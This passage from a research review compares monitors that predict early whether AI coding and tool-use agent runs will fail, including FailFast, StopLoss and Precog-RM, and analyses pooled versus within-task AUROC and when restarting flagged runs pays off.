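Besides the final result, FailFast learns from two other kinds of evidence. To get a progress target g, the researchers replayed each run's commands, ran the hidden tests on the intermediate patches, and measured what share of the tests the repair must fix were passing. The target is 0 until the agent's first edit, keeps its last value between edits, and returns to 0 if the agent undoes its changes. FailFast uses the hidden tests only in training, so it has to estimate g when it watches a new run.

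The other evidence comes from pairs of partial runs, one from a success and one from a failure. Both belong to the same task and have been cut in the same tenth of the run, so neither the difficulty of the task nor the stage of the work can explain the difference in outcome. With L as the logarithmic loss from the previous section, training reduces

loss = L(q, y) + 0.5 L(a, g) + 0.25 log(1 + e^−(s₊ − s₋))

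Here q is the predicted chance of success, y is the final result, and a is the predicted test progress. The successful and failed partial runs have raw scores s₊ and s₋. The last logarithm is 0.69 when these scores are equal and 0.13 when s₊ is higher by 2.

The progress target helped less than one might expect given the resources it required. In a separate comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, adding it raised recall from 35.5% to 41.7% at a 5% false-positive rate, but only from 54.8% to 55.2% at 10%, and slightly lowered recall at 25%. A similar target for the tests that passed from the start did not help, so the researchers dropped it.

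FailFast scores each step with a small formula that combines the predicted chance of success, the predicted test progress and the share of the step budget already used. Each step that scores above a threshold counts as a vote to stop, and the alarm goes off after a set number of votes, either in total or in a row. FailFast ignores the first 20 steps because its early scores are noisy. This wait probably loses only part of the possible saving, since the median point of no return was step 31 in the failures that Shen and colleagues traced.

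### What the alarms stop

The researchers tested FailFast on five runs of each of the 100 test tasks and pooled the results, so these figures are also across tasks. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 66.6% of the runs. At a 5% target, FailFast caught 30.5% of the failures and wrongly stopped 4.8% of the successes. Out of 100 runs, that means

failures stopped = 0.305 × 33.4 = 10.2

successes stopped = 0.048 × 66.6 = 3.2

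so it stops about 13 runs, of which 3 would have succeeded. The table gives the same calculation for the other agents, all watched by the monitor that had trained on Qwen3.6-27B, and for a much looser limit.

| Agent and false-positive target | Recall | Stopped, out of 100 runs | Of these, would have succeeded | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 5% | 34.7% | 20.4 | 2.4 | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 5% | 30.5% | 13.4 | 3.2 | 20.4% |
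| Gemma4-31B, 5% | 27.2% | 13.4 | 2.4 | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 5% | 22.7% | 10.6 | 3.2 | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 25% | 68.3% | 38.8 | 16.0 | 49.0% |

At the 25% target, FailFast saves half the tokens but lowers the number of solved tasks from about 67 to 51 in 100. Wang and colleagues use this setting only with a restart.

Stopping 13.4% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs saves 20.4% of its tokens because failing runs tend to be long and their late steps use the most tokens. Length alone is therefore a decent warning sign of failure. A rule based only on the number of steps caught 19.8% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures at the same target and saved 11.4% of tokens. A version of AgentStop that the researchers adapted to check every step saved 12.5%, only slightly more than the step-count rule. For Qwen3.5-9B, the step-count rule had the same recall as FailFast but raised its alarms later, so it saved 10.9% of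 tokens compared with FailFast's 15.7%.

Part of FailFast's accuracy doesn't depend on the agent's recent work. With only the bug report and the step count as input, its recall for Qwen3.6-27B at the 5% target was 22.8%, about three-quarters of the 30.5% it reached when it also had the recent steps.

The researchers also chose the thresholds on the evaluation runs, which almost guarantees that the false-positive rates match their targets. A check that kept tasks separate gave nearly the same results. If an agent succeeds more than about 86% of the time, a monitor with the recall and false-positive rate that FailFast had for Qwen3.6-27B at the 5% target would stop more runs that would have succeeded than runs that would have failed.

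### A threshold that failed to transfer

StopLoss, a monitor for coding agents (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *StopLoss*), also reads only text, but less of it: the step number and the last three actions with their results. Five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model each score this text, and the monitor averages their scores. The researchers trained the models on runs by GPT-5.6 models on 4,867 tasks from SWE-rebench, another collection of bug fixes. Every excerpt from a failed run is labelled "abort", even if it comes from before anything went wrong. Excerpts from successful runs are labelled "continue" or, near the end, "deliver".

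The monitor checks a run at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and stops it the first time the score for "abort" crosses a threshold. To set the threshold for GPT-5.6 Luna, the researchers took the highest score from each of 90 successful SWE-rebench runs and chose a threshold that 5% of those scores exceeded. Using each run's highest score is the right way to count false alarms, because a single crossing ends the run. But 5% of 90 is only four or five runs, so the threshold is imprecise. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they used 76 successful runs from the two test benchmarks and excluded those runs' tasks from the test.

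The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages. Each agent attempted each task once, so the results are across tasks, not across repeated attempts at the same task. The SWE-bench Pro tasks come from just three Python projects.

| Benchmark and agent | Successes stopped | Failures stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −4.5% |
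| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −30.6% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the threshold that stopped 1% of successful runs on Verified stopped 28% of them on Pro, where most of the stopped runs would have succeeded. AUROC barely changed (0.62 and 0.61), so it did not reveal the problem. Liang and colleagues note that successful runs are longer on Pro, with a median of 16 steps instead of 13, and so go through more checks. But the median run goes through only four checks instead of three, which can hardly explain the whole difference. The monitor probably also scores successful runs on Pro more like failures.

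The cost per solved task still fell by 24%, because total spending fell by about 45% while the number of solved tasks fell by 28%. That could be a good bargain for someone paying for solutions, but the drop in solved tasks would seriously distort an evaluator's measurement of the agent's success rate.

### Other runs of the same task

A monitor can avoid confusing a hard task with a bad run by comparing the run only with other runs of the same task. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) do this in *Divergent Paths* with a model called Precog-RM. A standard text encoder turns each action and reply into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A small neural network then converts the whole sequence of lists into a single point.

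For each task, the model needs a few finished runs with known results. It averages the points of the successes and of the failures to get two centres. If a new run lies at distance d_s from the success centre and d_f from the failure centre, its predicted chance of success is

p = e^(−d_s) / (e^(−d_s) + e^(−d_f))

With distances of 1 and 3, p is 0.88. The network learns where to place the runs by training on many tasks. In each round of training, it gets four successful and four failed runs of one task as references and classifies eight other runs of that task. To train it to make predictions during a run, the researchers cut these eight runs off at random steps. The network then needs no further training for a new task.

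The tests covered customer service (τ²-bench), multi-turn tool calls (BFCLv3) and the diagnosis of simulated patients (AgentClinic). Three models made 50 runs per task, and the researchers kept only tasks with both successes and failures. They computed AUROC within each task and then averaged it, so task difficulty can't inflate it. With about 33 labelled runs per task, AUROC was 0.93–0.95 on τ²-bench, 0.87–0.92 on BFCLv3 and 0.78–0.87 on AgentClinic. These figures are for finished runs (without the final diagnosis in AgentClinic), so they measure how well the monitor classifies outcomes after the fact.

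For unfinished runs, Precog-RM stops and records a success as soon as p rises above a threshold, or a failure as soon as p falls below one minus that threshold. These accuracies are pooled across the held-out tasks, but each prediction compares a run only with other runs of the same task.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Runs stopped early | Correct among these | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.9 | 45% | 84% | 20% |
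| BFCLv3 | 0.9 | 37% | 90% | 16% |
| τ²-bench | 0.8 | 69% | 74% | roughly 40% |
| BFCLv3 | 0.8 | 56% | 77% | roughly 30% |
| AgentClinic | 0.8 | 25% | near chance | – |

If the probabilities were accurate when the model stopped, at least 80% of the predictions at the 0.8 threshold would be correct. Only 74% and 77% were, so the model is overconfident when it first crosses the threshold. The accuracies also count both wrongly predicted successes and wrongly predicted failures as errors, so they can't be compared with FailFast's false-positive rates.

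Failure is hard to predict mid-run on AgentClinic because a model can often reach the diagnosis from its own medical knowledge, whatever it asks the patient. Gill and colleagues found no confirmed drop in success in 62–83% of the cases with mixed results when the model could not order tests. Mid-run prediction was still near chance after they excluded these cases.

Precog-RM also makes little use of the order of events. Adding information about each step's position lowered its AUROC in one test from 0.91 to 0.81. The model therefore seems to predict success from actions and replies that occur in successful runs, and to use little information about how one led to another.

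### The agent's own forecast

Asking the agent how the run is going requires no training, but the results so far are poor. Kaddour and colleagues showed the unfinished run to a second copy of the same model, which could also read the code but not run it. As runs progressed, Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts grew more pessimistic but no better at telling successful runs from failed ones, and the other two models did little better. GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35% of the tasks. Its average forecast of success fell from 67% a quarter of the way through to 47% at three-quarters, while its AUROC stayed at 0.51–0.53. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% and its average forecast was still 67% at the last check, although its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

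For Claude, the forecast fell by an average of 46 percentage points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. An alarm that stopped a run when the forecast dropped sharply would therefore have tended to stop successful runs more often than failed ones.

The models ranked tasks by likelihood of success at least as well before any work had started as they did when reviewing the finished patch. Given only the bug report and the code, GPT had an AUROC of 0.62, Claude 0.64 and Gemini 0.53. With the finished patch, the figures were 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. These differences could be due to chance, since each of the 100 tasks was run only once, but they give no sign that seeing the work helped. When the models were asked to look for bugs in the patch instead, Claude's AUROC rose to 0.64, while GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches.

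More recent models also judge their own runs only slightly better than chance. Liang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge their own runs from the same three-step excerpts that StopLoss reads, and the models' AUROC was 0.60–0.64. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, reached 0.75 on Sonnet's Verified runs, where it caught 32% of the failures and stopped 4% of the runs that would have succeeded. However, its checks cost $127 for 425 runs, and the cost per solved task rose by 35%.

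Pham and colleagues also gave the agent a tool to quit when it judged that it should. On FRAMES, this reduced wasted energy by 17% but lowered accuracy from 62% to 58%. AgentStop did better on both measures.

### What each monitor needs

Monitors that need less access to the agent's internals tend to need more labelled runs, but the agent's own forecast needs none.

| Monitor | Access to the agent | Labelled runs behind it | Finished runs of the new task | Accuracy computed |
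|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentStop | Token probabilities | One per task, 500 for coding | None | Across tasks |
| Activation probes | Activations | 800 per agent and environment | None | Across tasks |
| FailFast | Text | 11 on each of 350 tasks | None | Across tasks |
| StopLoss | Text | Runs on 4,867 tasks | None | Across tasks |
| Precog-RM | Text | 50 per task and model | Several, with both outcomes | Within tasks |
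| Own forecast | Text | None | None | Across tasks |

Precog-RM's requirement for finished runs is the hardest to meet in an ordinary evaluation, where each task often gets a single run. If an agent solves a task 10% of the time, collecting four successes takes 40 runs on average. The method suits reinforcement learning better because the agent already attempts each task many times.

A monitor can become useless when developers change the agent, which is when they most want an inexpensive evaluation. In experiments by Pham and colleagues, classifiers transferred fairly well between two sets of web questions, with an AUROC of 0.64–0.66, but not between Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-1.7B. The smaller model's token probabilities were hardly related to success, so even a classifier trained on that model's runs did no better than guessing.

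Monitors that read text transfer better to new agents. FailFast worked on three agents it wasn't trained on, given a new threshold for each, but a monitor trained on the agent's own runs saved more. At the 5% target, the saving rose from 15.7% to 27.4% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14.6% to 22.8% for Gemma4-31B. For Gemma, the specialised monitor caught slightly fewer failures, so its alarms must have come earlier or in longer runs. Wang and colleagues tested FailFast only on SWE-bench Verified, so it is unknown whether its thresholds would hold on another benchmark.

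Precog-RM generalized to new models much better than to new kinds of task. Its AUROC on finished runs by an unseen model averaged 0.80 after training on one other model and 0.84 after training on two, close to the 0.86 it reached on models seen in training. On an unseen benchmark, it did no better than the same network without any training.

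## Whether predictors read the run or only the task

Most of the accuracy figures in the previous section pool runs of different tasks, so a monitor can score well by looking only at the task. When researchers compare only runs of the same task by the same agent, early predictors for coding agents do little better than guessing. Prediction works better late in a run, for some weaker agents, and for monitors that can compare the run with labelled runs of the same task.

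### Two bugs in Django

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved django-10914 in nine of ten runs and django-10973 in one of ten. A rule that ignores the runs could give every attempt at django-10914 a 90% chance of success and every one at django-10973 a 10% chance. The 20 runs include ten successes and ten failures, so there are 100 pairs of a success and a failure to rank.

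| Successful run from | Failed run from | Pairs | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 81 | 81 |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 1 | 0 |

The rule scores 90 out of 100 points, so its pooled AUROC is 0.900. Its within-task AUROC is 0.500, because every pair from the same task is a tie. An evaluator who used this rule to stop runs would stop all ten attempts at django-10973, including the one that succeeds, and would let the one failing attempt at django-10914 continue.

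### Pairs from the same task are rare

Any pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two others:

A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross

A_within covers pairs from the same task and agent, A_cross covers all other pairs, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and agent. In the Django example, w is 0.18, A_within is 0.5, and A_cross is 81/82, or 0.988, which gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

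To calculate A_within, let task u have S_u successes, F_u failures and an AUROC of A_u:

A_within = Σ S_u F_u A_u / Σ S_u F_u

In within-task AUROC, a task with five successes and five failures contributes 25 success-failure pairs, and a task with nine successes and one failure contributes nine. Tasks that the agent always or never solves contribute none, so the metric describes only the tasks on which the agent's results vary.

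The weight w shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows. With 250 copies of the Django pair, there would be 4,500 same-task pairs among 6.25 million, or 0.07%. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured a share of 0.068% in a real collection of ten runs on each of 500 tasks, and smaller shares in larger collections. At that weight, going from random to perfect ranking within every task would directly add only 0.0003 to pooled AUROC. A predictor that reads runs well would also rank runs of different tasks better, so a high pooled AUROC could come from reading the run or from reading only the task.

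Many evaluations contain no same-task pairs. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, derives the same decomposition for reasoning models and points out that w is zero when each problem has a single attempt, as is the case in the AgentStop and StopLoss tests described earlier. With such data, researchers can only check whether the monitor improves on a baseline that uses only the task.

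A predictor tested on new tasks may still rely only on the task. It can't have memorised which of them fail, but the bug report still gives clues to difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model predicted success on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks with an AUROC of 0.841 before the agent had started, and 0.786 when given only the problem statement.

### Most runs of a task end the same way

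*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 coding runs to measure how strongly a run's result depends on its task. The runs used four combinations of model and scaffold: Qwen3-Coder, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands, and Qwen3.5-122B in SWE-agent. The intraclass correlation was between 0.71 and 0.82, on a scale where 0 means runs of the same task are no more alike than any others and 1 means they always end the same way.

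For Qwen3-Coder, which succeeded in 48% of its runs, the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task was 0.80. Two runs of the same task therefore have different results only about 10% of the time (0.50 × (1 − 0.80)), compared with about half the time for two runs of different tasks. Tasks that were hard in one scaffold also tended to be hard in another. On 7,102 tasks that Qwen3.5 attempted in both OpenHands and SWE-agent, the success rates per task had a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two scaffolds.

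A predictor can get a high pooled score from little more than the agent's past success rate on each task. Srinivasan and colleagues calculated each task's success rate from half of its runs and used it to score the other half. Pooled AUROC was 0.97 and within-task AUROC was 0.50, and adding counts of the agent's early actions changed neither figure.

### What the first steps add

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested a range of predictors on repeated runs from four public sources:

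- 80,036 SWE-agent runs by three Llama 3 models
- 67,074 OpenHands runs by Qwen3-Coder on SWE-rebench
- 6,834 runs by 17 models on LiveClawBench, which covers ten domains
- ten runs on each of 500 SWE-bench tasks by Laguna-XS.2, and ten more by Qwen3.6-35B

The agents had both successes and failures on only 22–41% of their tasks. The researchers trained their own predictors on features such as message lengths, errors, repetition and the words in the run, and always tested them on new tasks. They also tested EarlyEval, the predictor by Shi and colleagues, and rebuilt Automata, a published monitor that summarises a run as a path through a few kinds of activity.

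| Predictor and agent | Read before predicting | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task, Llama 3 | Nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Run features, Llama 3 | 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Run features, Llama 3 | 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Run features, Llama 3 | 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Run features, Qwen3-Coder | 2 to 20 turns | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
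| Automata, Llama 3 | 1 turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| EarlyEval, Qwen3-Coder | Nothing from the run | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
| EarlyEval, Qwen3-Coder | Whole run | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

The failure rate in the first row is known only in hindsight, so an evaluator can't use it for a new task. The researchers call this predictor a difficulty oracle and use it to show how high a pooled score can go without any information about the run. A realistic version, given the bug report and the name of the code library, scored only 0.598 for the Llama models and 0.616 for Qwen3-Coder.

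On LiveClawBench, even a finished run added little to predictions based on the task's history, at least with the features tested. The history consisted of the results of the agent's other runs at the task, typically two, and gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Features of the complete current run gave 0.726 on their own. Adding them to the history improved the ranking slightly, raising the AUROC to 0.923, but left the Brier score, which also reflects calibration, at 0.103.

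Probes on activations did no better than predictors based on text. Across four points in the first ten turns, their within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B, the two SWE-bench models. The same activations identified the code library almost perfectly, so the probes could pick up information about the task. A much simpler predictor, based only on the length of the run so far, beat the best Laguna-XS.2 probe on pooled AUROC at all four points, but its within-task AUROC was 0.502–0.503.

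The Laguna-XS.2 data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a small effect such as 0.53. The researchers also left out every Laguna-XS.2 run longer than 16,000 tokens so that the replays would fit into memory. The result is therefore weak evidence about long runs, which take the most compute to finish.

### A second test at 20,000 tokens

Srinivasan and colleagues cut their runs at fixed token counts, mainly 20,000. By then, 88% of the Qwen3-Coder runs had executed a test command and 33% had edited code. The first predictor was a logistic regression on counts from the bug report, such as its length and the number of files it mentions. Adding 18 counts of what the agent had done so far raised pooled AUROC from 0.57 to 0.61. Within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50, so the early actions helped somewhat to predict how hard a bug was, but not which attempt would fix it.

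That distinction is easy to miss because evidence from a run may be about the task rather than about how that run is going. If the first search returns forty candidate files, the bug is probably hard, but nearly every run would find the same files.

A predictor trained on mixed tasks might learn mostly to recognize difficulty, because difficulty explains most of the results. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained another regression only on comparisons between successful and failed runs of the same task. Its within-task AUROC for Qwen3-Coder was 0.50 (95% interval 0.49–0.51), based on 38,447 pairs from 1,737 tasks. For the other three combinations it was 0.48, 0.50 and 0.51. Splitting the tasks into easy, medium and hard groups made no difference.

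They also adapted FailFast's 0.6-billion-parameter model. Each training step used one successful and one failed run of the same task, so the model couldn't reduce its error by judging the task's difficulty. On 32,406 runs its within-task AUROC was again 0.50 (0.48–0.51). This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had probably overfitted. On new code libraries it was often confidently wrong, with a logarithmic loss of 0.88 to 1.79, compared with 0.69 for always answering 50%. The regressions are much less prone to overfitting, but they only count actions, so they can't distinguish sensible edits from foolish ones.

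The two studies agree, but they are not fully independent. They share an author, and their largest null results come from the same 67,074 Qwen3-Coder runs. The other three combinations of model and scaffold are a separate test, and their results were also near chance at 20,000 tokens.

Successful and failed attempts at the same task eventually become distinguishable. For finished runs, Srinivasan and colleagues measured how many of the separate changes in the human repair the agent's edits had touched. This overlap predicted success with a within-task AUROC of 0.62. That is modest for a measure that uses both the finished patch and the correct answer, but failing agents often edit the right code and get the details wrong.

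### The same pattern in reasoning models

Researchers have reported AUROCs of 0.79–0.95 for predicting from a reasoning model's activations whether it will solve a problem, in one case after four tokens. Bulut tested how much of this performance could come from the problem alone, using 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 mathematics problems. The predictor scored each solution by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. It reached an AUROC of 0.873, although 92% of the problems had just one other attempt.

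Bulut then reconstructed the four-token result using a smaller reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had attempted 128 problems 256 times each. A probe on the first four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. The same probe scored 0.496 when applied within each of the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. The within-problem score stayed near chance at all ten points tested, up to token 512.

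The pooled score also fell as the model wrote more, to 0.586 by token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32. If the probe had been tracking the solution's progress, its accuracy should have risen. Bulut attributes the drop to early activations still carrying information about the question, which fades as the model generates more text.

The activations contained some information about individual attempts. After removing each problem's average activations and retraining the probe, Bulut found a within-problem AUROC of 0.556 at token 32 and 0.52–0.54 later. A probe fitted separately to each problem did well on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78–0.92 after four tokens. In two of those three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

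Bulut found a similar problem with resuming partial solutions many times. If each continuation gets 1,024 tokens, the success rate may jump partway through a solution only because the remaining work has become short enough to fit, even though the jump looks like a breakthrough. To test this, Bulut compared continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Across 89 problems and two small models, only one of 178 cases still met the criteria for a breakthrough. Continuing a partial solution did beat a fresh attempt in all nine cases with an exactly matched budget, but a fresh attempt could usually succeed too if it got more tokens.

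### Later steps and weaker agents

Among the 63,657 Llama 3 runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose steadily from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Training a predictor directly on same-task comparisons helped a little, giving 0.547 after five turns. Srinivasan and colleagues found a slower rise for Qwen3-Coder, to 0.52 at 30,000 tokens, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000. Their other three combinations were still indistinguishable from chance at 40,000 tokens.

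Failures also seem harder to predict in stronger agents. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.662 between a model's capability and within-task AUROC. The weakest model had an AUROC of 0.832, and the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. Within the Llama family, AUROC after ten turns was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.569 for the largest. This may be because weak agents often fail in obvious ways, by looping or repeating errors, while a strong agent's failed run looks much like its successful ones.

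Each model's LiveClawBench AUROC has a standard error of about 0.08, because the 1,000 same-task pairs come to only about 59 per model. The AUROCs of the two strongest models are therefore consistent with 0.5, and the order of models in the middle means little. The weakest model's 0.832 is too high to be chance. The overall trend is also unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), but it is a correlation between models that differ in many other ways.

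### Checkpoints that look ahead

Some published scores are too high because researchers made the prediction at a fixed fraction of each run, which requires knowing how long the run will last. A check a quarter of the way through comes after step 5 in a 20-step run and after step 20 in an 80-step run. The amount of text available to the predictor therefore reveals the run's final length, which is related to whether the agent completes the task.

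Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this leak with Automata. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% point but 0.566 at a fixed turn, when it had read about as much. The final length alone gave 0.614. The self-forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected at a quarter, half and three quarters of each run have the same flaw, although they were mostly close to chance. Wang and colleagues avoid the leak in FailFast's alarm rule by counting steps as a share of the 100-step budget, which is known from the start.

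Another problem is that late checkpoints include only runs that are still going. At 60,000 tokens, just 23% of the Qwen3-Coder runs were left. The Llama 3 sample fell from 79,929 runs at turn 2 to 35,554 at turn 20, and the number of tasks with both successes and failures fell from 926 to 620. If longer runs are easier to predict, AUROC will rise at later checkpoints even if predictions for individual runs don't improve.

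Following the same runs throughout rules out changes caused by some runs ending early. The rise from 0.509 to 0.598 was measured this way, with all 63,657 runs present at each point. The 0.653 at turn 20 and the 0.56 at 60,000 tokens were not measured on a fixed set of runs, so they may partly reflect which runs lasted that long. In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, over a third of runs finished within two rounds, so the AUROCs for later rounds also cover a different group of runs than the first-round AUROC does.

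### Evidence that monitors do read the run

FailFast and the adapted model that failed at 20,000 tokens both learned from matched pairs, but FailFast has two advantages. Wang and colleagues also trained it on test progress, and it keeps checking the run after step 20, while the adapted model made all its predictions at one early point.

FailFast's recall gives some indication of how much the monitor uses the agent's recent steps. The table compares the full monitor with a version that had only the bug report and the step count.

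| Agent and false-positive target | With recent steps | Without recent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 5% | 39.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 10% | 55.2% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 5% | 30.5% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 10% | 45.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 25% | 68.3% | 56.3% |

Recent steps add about 8 to 12 percentage points of recall, except for the weaker agent at the strictest setting, which is decent evidence that the text of the run helps. But recall is calculated across all tasks together, so some of the gain could come from steps that reveal a hard bug, as they did in the regressions at 20,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues don't report a within-task AUROC.

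The strongest evidence that predictors read the run comes from Precog-RM, whose high AUROCs were calculated among runs of the same task. Gill and colleagues found that it needs few labelled runs of a task. With one successful and one failed run to compare against, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 on τ²-bench, 0.84 on BFCLv3 and 0.71 on AgentClinic. With eight of each, it reached 0.93, 0.89 and 0.81.

Even without Precog-RM's trained network, comparing a run with the averages of the task's successful and failed runs predicts the outcome with an AUROC of 0.79–0.90 on the first two benchmarks. Successful and failed runs of these tasks contain visibly different actions and replies.

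These AUROCs are for finished runs. For unfinished runs, Gill and colleagues report only the accuracy of early stops (84–90% at the stricter threshold), which depends on how often each task succeeds. On a task with a 90% success rate, a monitor that always predicts success is right 90% of the time but has a within-task AUROC of 0.5. The published accuracies are probably better overall than always predicting success would achieve, but we can't tell by how much without the success rates of the stopped runs' tasks.

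Ruan and colleagues' probes are the hardest to interpret. In the first round, some of the probes already did well, while predictors that used only observable behaviour were barely better than chance. Ruan and colleagues take this to mean that failure is detectable in activations before it is detectable in behaviour. But the same gap would be expected if the activations mainly encoded the task's difficulty, since behavioural features such as output length and error counts contain almost no information about the task itself. Even the sharp rise over the first three rounds in WebShop could partly reflect difficulty, because a search that finds no suitable product may mean the task is hard.

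### What could explain the disagreement

Attempts at the same coding task can already differ in their chance of success at the early stage where predictors do poorly. Shen and colleagues traced failures of Qwen3.6-27B by resuming runs, and half of those failures had almost no chance of success left by step 31. A monitor that flagged exactly the runs with almost no chance left would flag half of the failures and very few successes. Its within-task AUROC would be 0.75 if it flagged no successes, and roughly 0.7 after allowing for the few flagged runs that recover. This estimate applies only to one agent on tasks of medium difficulty, but it suggests that by this stage current monitors miss a good deal of information already in the run.

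How far into a run each study makes its predictions can explain some of the conflict between FailFast and the critical studies, because FailFast ignores the steps where those studies found the least signal. Precog-RM's results differ from theirs even on finished runs, so timing can't explain that conflict. On finished coding runs, EarlyEval's within-task AUROC was below 0.58, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' own features reached 0.656 for one of the SWE-bench models. Precog-RM's figures for finished runs on other benchmarks were between 0.78 and 0.95.

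The strength of the agent doesn't explain that gap either. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the strongest of Gill and colleagues' three models in customer service, and Precog-RM predicted its τ²-bench runs better than the other two models' runs. They also found that a strong agent's history can determine more of the result. When they repeated only the final diagnosis of AgentClinic runs ten times, GPT-5.6 Terra was consistently right or consistently wrong in 95% of runs, compared with 40–61% for the three weaker models. For those models, even a predictor that read the interview perfectly would reach an AUROC of only 0.89–0.95.

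The most likely explanation is that Precog-RM has solved and failed examples of the same task. These examples show which refund or booking the agent should make, and in customer service this action appears explicitly in the text. A general monitor has to work out what a correct run would look like. The type of task probably matters too, because a wrong code patch may differ from a correct one by a single condition, and a text encoder could easily give the two similar embeddings.

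Researchers could distinguish between these explanations using the existing SWE-bench runs, which include ten attempts per task by each of two models. They would give one monitor a few labelled runs of each task and another none, then compare their within-task AUROC at fixed steps, always on the same surviving runs. If the labelled examples raised AUROC at step 20 well above 0.5, general monitors would be failing because they lack information about the task. If both monitors stayed near 0.5 until the end, the problem would be how they represent coding runs.

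The runs needed for FailFast already exist, because Wang and colleagues collected eleven for each of their 100 test tasks. In Shen and colleagues' sample of eight runs per task, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded on some runs and failed on others for 30% of tasks. About 30 of the test tasks should therefore be usable, each with 10 to 30 pairs of one successful and one failed run. Around 600 pairs in total would give a standard error of about 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish a within-task AUROC of 0.65 from guessing, but not one of 0.55.

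## When stopping or restarting on a prediction pays

Restarting runs that a monitor predicts will fail raises an agent's success rate only if the new runs succeed more often than the stopped runs would have. A monitor that is right about nine runs in ten can therefore still lower the success rate. In the largest replay of coding runs, restarting from scratch almost never met this condition within a fixed token budget. Making the stopped run's edits available to the new run has worked better, as has stopping runs whose work already looks finished.

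### The gain from a restart

Let s be the share of runs that succeed if nobody interferes. A monitor flags a share TPR of the failing runs and a share FPR of the successful ones, and the evaluator replaces every flagged run with a fresh attempt. If the replacements succeed at rate r within the remaining budget, then

gain = [(1 − s)·TPR + s·FPR]·r − s·FPR

The bracket is the share of runs the monitor flags, so the first term gives the successes gained by replacing those runs. The last term gives the successes lost to false alarms. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, derive an equivalent formula and apply it to a monitor with s = 0.5, TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.1. This monitor classifies 90% of runs correctly regardless of what happens after an alarm, but its gain, 0.5r − 0.05, depends on r.

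| Replacement's success rate | Change in the agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | −5 points |
| 10% | 0 |
| 50% | +20 points |
| 80% | +35 points |

The gain is positive when r exceeds the share of flagged runs that would have succeeded, which is one minus the monitor's precision. In this example that share is 10%.

The success rate r has to be measured on the runs that replace flagged ones, and it can be far below the agent's average. Suppose an agent always solves half of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the other half. A monitor that recognises the hard tasks flags exactly the failing runs. Using the agent's 50% average as r in the formula predicts a gain of 25 points, but the real gain is zero because every replacement retries a task the agent can't solve. This matters in practice because early monitors mostly detect hard tasks.

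A wrong decision about a single run lowers the chance of success by the difference between r and V, the run's own chance of success. If a fresh run has a 40% chance, abandoning a run with a 45% chance loses 5 percentage points and abandoning one with a 90% chance loses 50, but accuracy counts each as one error.

### The most a perfect alarm could add

An alarm that caught every failing run and no successful ones would raise the success rate by (1 − s)r, where s is the success rate without restarts and r is the success rate of the replacement runs. If each replacement also had the full budget, r would equal s on any given task, and the gain would be s(1 − s). That is 25 percentage points on a task the agent solves half the time, 9 points on one it solves 90% of the time, and zero on one it always or never solves.

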